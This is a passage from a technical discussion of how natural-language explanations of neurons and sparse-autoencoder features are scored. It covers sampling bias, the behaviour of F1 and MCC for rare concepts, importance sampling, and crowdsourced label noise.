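This is 93 percent for γ = 0.1, 22 percent for 0.01 and 2.5 percent for 0.001. In the simulation, the score fell for 92.8, 22.6 and 2.7 percent of neurons, respectively. For a rare concept, the sample almost never contains the examples that would show that an explanation is too broad.

MCC and F1 have the same problem on such a sample. Suppose a concept occurs in 2 percent of texts and a neuron fires on 0.2 percent, all of which have the concept. The neuron's true F1 is 0.18 and its true MCC is 0.31. In about 64 percent of samples built this way, the random texts include none where the concept is present but the neuron doesn't fire, so both scores are 1.

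In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a GPT-4 score of at least 0.8. They checked whether each neuron fired on all text that fits its explanation and on no other text. For the first part, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the explanation. For the second, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron.

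The average F1 was 0.56. Recall was 0.64 and precision 0.50, so half of the firings did not match the explanation. For example, one neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence and fired on part of a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the GPT-4 score.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the cause with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that wrongly includes "2001" as well. The original score used five top-activating examples and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the random examples would include it only about 0.5 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the explanation would look perfect.

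Two features of the study make the explanations look somewhat worse than they are. The study counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero, while GPT-4 had based its explanations on strong activations, so a higher threshold might have raised precision. All 300 neurons also had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range in which even a useful score would correlate weakly with F1. The F1 of 0.56 is still much lower than one would expect from scores of 0.8 or more.

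MCC would have been useless on these sentences because every one either fits the explanation or activates the neuron, so there are no true negatives. With TN = 0, the numerator of MCC is −FP · FN, which can't be positive however good the neuron is. F1 doesn't use true negatives, which is an advantage here.

Huang and colleagues also copied activations from one input to another to see whether the model's output changed accordingly. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 scores mostly had no more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen because they were active on the concept's tokens and inactive on others had a much larger effect, though it took hundreds of them together to change the output. Activity on both kinds of token was therefore a better guide to what the model uses than the GPT-4 score, which was based on top and random examples.

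### Correcting the sample and the labels

Oversampling strong activations is harmless if one corrects for it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does so with importance sampling. It weights each example by its share of the full dataset divided by its chance of entering the sample, so an example that was ten times too likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. One can apply the same weights to the four counts and then compute F1 and MCC with the usual formulas.

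The weights remove the bias, but if the concept is rare outside the strongest activations, 25 random examples will usually contain none of it. The method therefore uses a cheap image model to estimate how likely each picture is to contain the concept, and sends raters mainly the pictures where this likelihood and the neuron's activation are both high. For neurons in an image classifier, this needed about a thirtieth as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

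Label errors are a separate problem. The crowdsourced raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". For a concept found in one picture in 1,000, a single rater with that error rate would wrongly label about 150 pictures as containing the concept for every one labeled correctly. Scored against those labels, a neuron that detected the concept perfectly would get an MCC of about 0.07 and an F1 of about 0.01.

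Majority voting can mislabel pictures when a concept is rare. If a concept is present in 1 percent of pictures and two of three raters say "yes", Bayes' rule gives only a 6 percent chance that it is present. If all three say "yes", the chance is 75 percent. Using these probabilities as labels instead of the majority vote reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

Similar sampling problems persist in work on sparse autoencoders. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that purely random examples can fail too. A feature that fires on 0.01 percent of tokens has about a 90 percent chance of not firing at all in a random sample of 1,000 tokens, which leaves no activations to test an explanation against.

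The way researchers cut the text can also affect scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines stored test examples for features of GPT-2 Small. Each activating example is a 17-token window centered on the strongest activation, so the peak is always at the ninth token. Scores for predicted activations were higher on the stored snippets than on natural windows for 44 of 49 features. The natural windows also differed in length and content, so the peak's position may not explain the whole difference. The study also doesn't show that the fixed position changed which features scored best.

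### F1 and MCC in later tests

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how many examples are needed for a score to settle near its true value. Their results cover accuracy, AUROC, IoU, precision and recall, but not F1 or MCC. How close IoU gets to its true value depends on the number of examples that activate the neuron or have the concept, rather than on the size of the dataset. The same holds for F1.

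Accuracy settled fastest in their simulations, but it can stay high when nearly all of a neuron's firings are false alarms, so a score should not be chosen for its stability alone. In two of the simulations, the neuron fires on 5 percent of examples, but the concept's frequency is 5 percent in the first and 0.1 percent in the second. Accuracy, computed from their tables, only falls from 0.96 to 0.95. F1 drops from 0.60 to 0.04 and MCC from 0.58 to 0.12, because 98 percent of the firings in the second simulation are false alarms.

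Recent studies of autoencoders use both scores. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents with labelled concepts by F1, then subtracts the F1 that the same search achieves on an autoencoder with random weights. Unlike the always-fire baseline, this accounts for the number of latents searched, since a larger autoencoder is more likely to contain a latent that matches by chance. The same correction would be sensible for MCC.

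*MAxBench* (2026) computes each feature's MCC at nine thresholds, keeps the best value, and selects the 16 highest-scoring features for each concept. Choosing a separate threshold for each feature avoids the main disadvantage of the binary scores in NeuronEval. However, it also gives each unrelated feature nine chances to score well, which inflates the best MCC.
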